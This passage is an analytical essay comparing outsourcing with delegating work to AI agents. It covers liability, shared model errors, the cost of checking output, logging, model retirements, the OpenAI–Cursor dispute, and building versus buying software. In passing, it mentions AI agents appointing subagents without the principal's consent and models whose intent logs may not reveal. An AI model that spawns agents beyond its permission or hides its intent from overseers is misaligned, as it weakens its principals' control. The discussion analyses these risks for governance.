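The law doesn't treat a program as a legal agent. Kolt cites the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, at least "at present". *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) concludes that there is always a human principal at the end of the chain, who may be liable for what the agents do. Air Canada faced this kind of liability when its chatbot gave Jake Moffatt the wrong advice.

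A client can try to recover its losses from the developer, but the contract may not allow it. Klotz (2026) notes in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* that companies selling AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for whether the code is correct or lawful. These disclaimers make AI riskier than a contractor that accepts penalties, though perhaps by less than it seems. The penalties in the first year of the Aspire contract were tiny compared with how far the contract exceeded its forecast cost.

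Work may also be harder to take back from an AI system than from a contractor. General Motors took work back by hiring its supplier's staff, but an AI developer's employees know how to build models and have probably never done the client's work. Other employers may have handed the same work to AI, leaving fewer experienced people to hire.

### Shared mistakes and delegated checking

A company that uses two contractors can compare their work. If each misses 10 percent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent get past both. A second copy of the same AI model may miss the same errors as the first, so nearly 10 percent could get through. Another developer's model should help, but its mistakes may overlap too, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

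One advantage of sharing a model is that the developer can correct a mistake in every copy at once, whereas a supplier has to retrain each employee. The client benefits only if somebody notices the mistake, and with only one model there are fewer disagreements to reveal it.

AI can also produce work faster than people can check it. Suppose contractors draft 25 contracts a day and one lawyer can review 30. If AI agents draft 150 a day, 120 go unread unless the company hires four more lawyers or slows the agents down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that whether AI adds to what people can do depends on how much effort they must spend checking its work. On this view, whether a task is routine matters less than how easily someone can measure the result.

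The cost of checking an AI system's work can make it more expensive than hiring a person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that AI should reduce negotiation and delay in routine work, but that the monitoring needed for high-stakes tasks may cancel the saving. A routine report might cost $400 from a contractor and $50 to check, or $5 from an AI system and $100 to check. The AI system is cheaper, at $105 against $450. For a safety assessment, the contractor might charge $2,000 and the checking might cost $500. If verifying the AI system's version costs $3,000, the contractor is cheaper at $2,500, even if the AI system's work is free.

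A company can save time by not checking an AI system's work, and its employees may skip the checks without telling anyone. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who each decide how much to delegate and how carefully to check. An employee who delegates a six-hour report and spends two hours checking it saves four hours. Skipping the check saves all six, but the company bears most of the loss from any error. The model predicts that some workers will delegate everything and check little, and letting them delegate only part of a task doesn't remove this conflict of interest. Outsourcing usually gave individual employees less opportunity to do this, because managers signed the contract and everyone knew which work had been outsourced.

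Companies may be tempted to have AI do the checking and managing as well. Outsourcing clients mostly kept those jobs, although HMRC kept too few people to do them well. An AI agent can also appoint other agents. Kolt describes AutoGPT, an early agent that could create assistants for itself. Under common law, a human agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. Companies could apply the same rule to AI, but they would need to enforce it through the software's permissions.

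A manager who gives final approval doesn't necessarily make the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* draws on an older distinction between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, which goes to whoever controls the information. If an AI agent reduces 40 bids to three, the manager who picks one has formal authority over the purchase but never considered the other 37. The manager could regain some control by checking a sample of the rejected bids, but doing this well requires knowing what a good bid looks like.

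### What clients can record and test

A company can test AI in ways that few contractors would accept. Before giving an agent any authority, the company could run it on 1,000 past cases with known answers, change its instructions and run them all again. If the agent makes no mistakes on 1,000 cases that resemble its real work, its error rate is probably below 0.3 percent. But an agent handling a million cases a year could still make up to 3,000 mistakes at that rate. The company also learns little from the test about how the agent will handle new kinds of cases, where a contractor might stop and ask.

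Clients can keep a complete log of an AI agent's actions and replay a case that went wrong. But as Klotz explains, the same input may produce different outputs. If an agent makes a mistake one time in 50, a single replay usually won't show it. A hundred replays would show it twice on average, and running them is far easier than asking a contractor to repeat the job.

Logs show what an AI agent did more reliably than they show why it did it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) considers the objection that technology could eventually let clients see everything inside an agent. It replies that models may store information in forms people can't interpret, so even full access might not reveal an agent's intent. Clients can't directly observe a contractor's intent either, so logging and bulk testing are still advantages over outsourcing, provided someone chooses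 good tests and reads the results.

### When the developer withdraws a model

A client that rents a model also has a human supplier, the company that developed it. That company can raise its prices, change the service or stop providing it.

OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5, o3 and several related models would stop working for outside software on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Versions that customers had *fine-tuned*, or trained further on their own data, would stop on the same day. The shutdown date was about 16 months after GPT-5's release. At that pace, a client would have to change models about seven times over the length of a ten-year outsourcing contract.

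For most programs, TecAdmin says, changing models only requires replacing the model's name in the code, but the replacement may cost more or behave differently. Suppose a company uses GPT-5 mini to read 10 billion tokens and write 1 billion each month, at a cost of $4,500. The same work costs $15,000 on GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends, but only $1,500 on the smaller GPT-6 Luna. The company can find out whether Luna is good enough only by testing it on its own work, so each time a model is retired, it needs someone who can tell whether the results are good.

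Google handles some model retirements differently. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) says that from 1 December 2026 Google would automatically send requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones. This avoids an interruption, but it also removes the warning an interruption would give, so a company that isn't paying attention may not notice that a different model is now doing its work.

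Developers publish the dates on which they will retire models, but a developer may also withdraw its models from a particular customer. On 14 August 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool that offered models from several developers. Two weeks later OpenAI said it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and would give Cursor no new models before then. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its contract allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership, and that the November date gave the longest notice the contract provided.

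OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, another of his companies and by then part of SpaceX, had violated those terms by using OpenAI's models to help train its own. OpenAI, the supplier, was worried about what a customer would learn from it, whereas Schwinn's supplier had learned from its customer and become a competitor.

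Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", International Business Times reports in *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic. Developers could have kept using those models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, and Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for its own models in Cursor.

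The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, would get all the GPT-6 models, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced. OpenAI said the agreement also included stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs.

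The companies did not disclose the financial terms or say what the protections were. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX wanted to protect an expensive purchase. Both explanations are plausible but unconfirmed.

Cursor was unusually well placed to cope with losing a supplier because it already offered other developers' models and its new owner had one too. A company that had built its customer service around one model would have had 76 days to choose another, rewrite its instructions and test the results. That may be enough for a simple chatbot, but the Inland Revenue took six months to move its computing from EDS to Capgemini, even though almost all the staff moved too. The dispute is evidence that AI developers will use their power over customers, but it is weaker evidence that customers can easily withstand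 it.

OpenAI also competed with Cursor, since it sells its own coding agent, Codex. Klotz points out that an outside AI provider can see a customer's source code, requirements and business rules while the model works on them. The contract determines what the provider may do with this information. A contractor also sees much of it, but the largest AI developers serve many industries at once and could enter several of them.

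Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that organizations remain accountable for AI while their suppliers gain control over how it works. Frimpong also argues that more regulation can make this worse, because companies respond with committees and policies instead of learning to manage the technology. The first claim fits rented models well, but the second is a theory without data. The rules for banks at least require exit plans, though many British financial firms haven't tested theirs.

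### Renting a model or running one

A company can avoid some of these problems by running an *open model*, one whose developer lets others download and use it, on its own computers. Nobody can retire that copy or cut the company off after a takeover. The company's code and data can stay in-house, and the model changes only when the company changes it, so earlier tests remain useful as long as the work stays the same.

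Open models, however, lag behind the best commercial ones, as Klotz notes, and companies that host their own tend to get improvements later. These companies also need people who can run the model and notice when it no longer suits the work. A company without such people might hire a contractor to run the model, which would be outsourcing again.

Many companies could reasonably rent a strong model for ordinary work and keep a weaker one ready for functions that must not stop. The weaker model is a real alternative only if the company regularly tries it on live work. The same is true of employees who are supposed to take over if the AI fails.

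### Building software instead of buying it

AI could also make companies less dependent on outside suppliers. If AI agents can write software cheaply, a company might build its own programs to replace those it rents from business software firms. Investors took this possibility seriously in early 2026, when an index of American software companies fell about 25 percent in three months.

Klotz thinks they overreacted, because 60 to 80 percent of a program's lifetime cost commonly goes to running, maintaining and improving it rather than writing it. Suppose a program costs $10 million over its lifetime, $3 million of it to write. If AI cuts the writing cost by 80 percent, the company saves $2.4 million, or 24 percent of the total. AI can reduce maintenance costs too, but somebody still has to check its changes and keep the system secure. Software suppliers can also use AI to cut their own costs,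 though Klotz expects them to spend much of the saving on new features.

He concludes that building makes most sense for simple tools and for programs that set a company apart from its competitors. Companies should usually keep buying regulated or critical systems, because established suppliers have certifications and records that would take years to reproduce. His paper applies existing theories to what AI can do and doesn't compare companies that built with companies that bought, so the categories are better treated as hypotheses.

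A company that builds this way owns its code but still rents the AI that writes it. Economists call this mix of ownership and outside supply a *hybrid*. Klotz argues that the company usually depends less on its AI developer than it would on a software supplier, because it can take its code to another AI developer. That holds only if its employees understand the code well enough to tell whether the next model has changed it correctly.

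Skill therefore limits who can benefit. Klotz holds that below a certain level of skill, building with AI isn't practical however cheap it becomes. He also warns that companies that buy everything may never develop the skills to judge an AI-built alternative. General Motors had kept some people who could direct its new programmers. A company with nobody like that could ask an AI agent to build the software, but it would have to rely on the agent's own report that the software worked.
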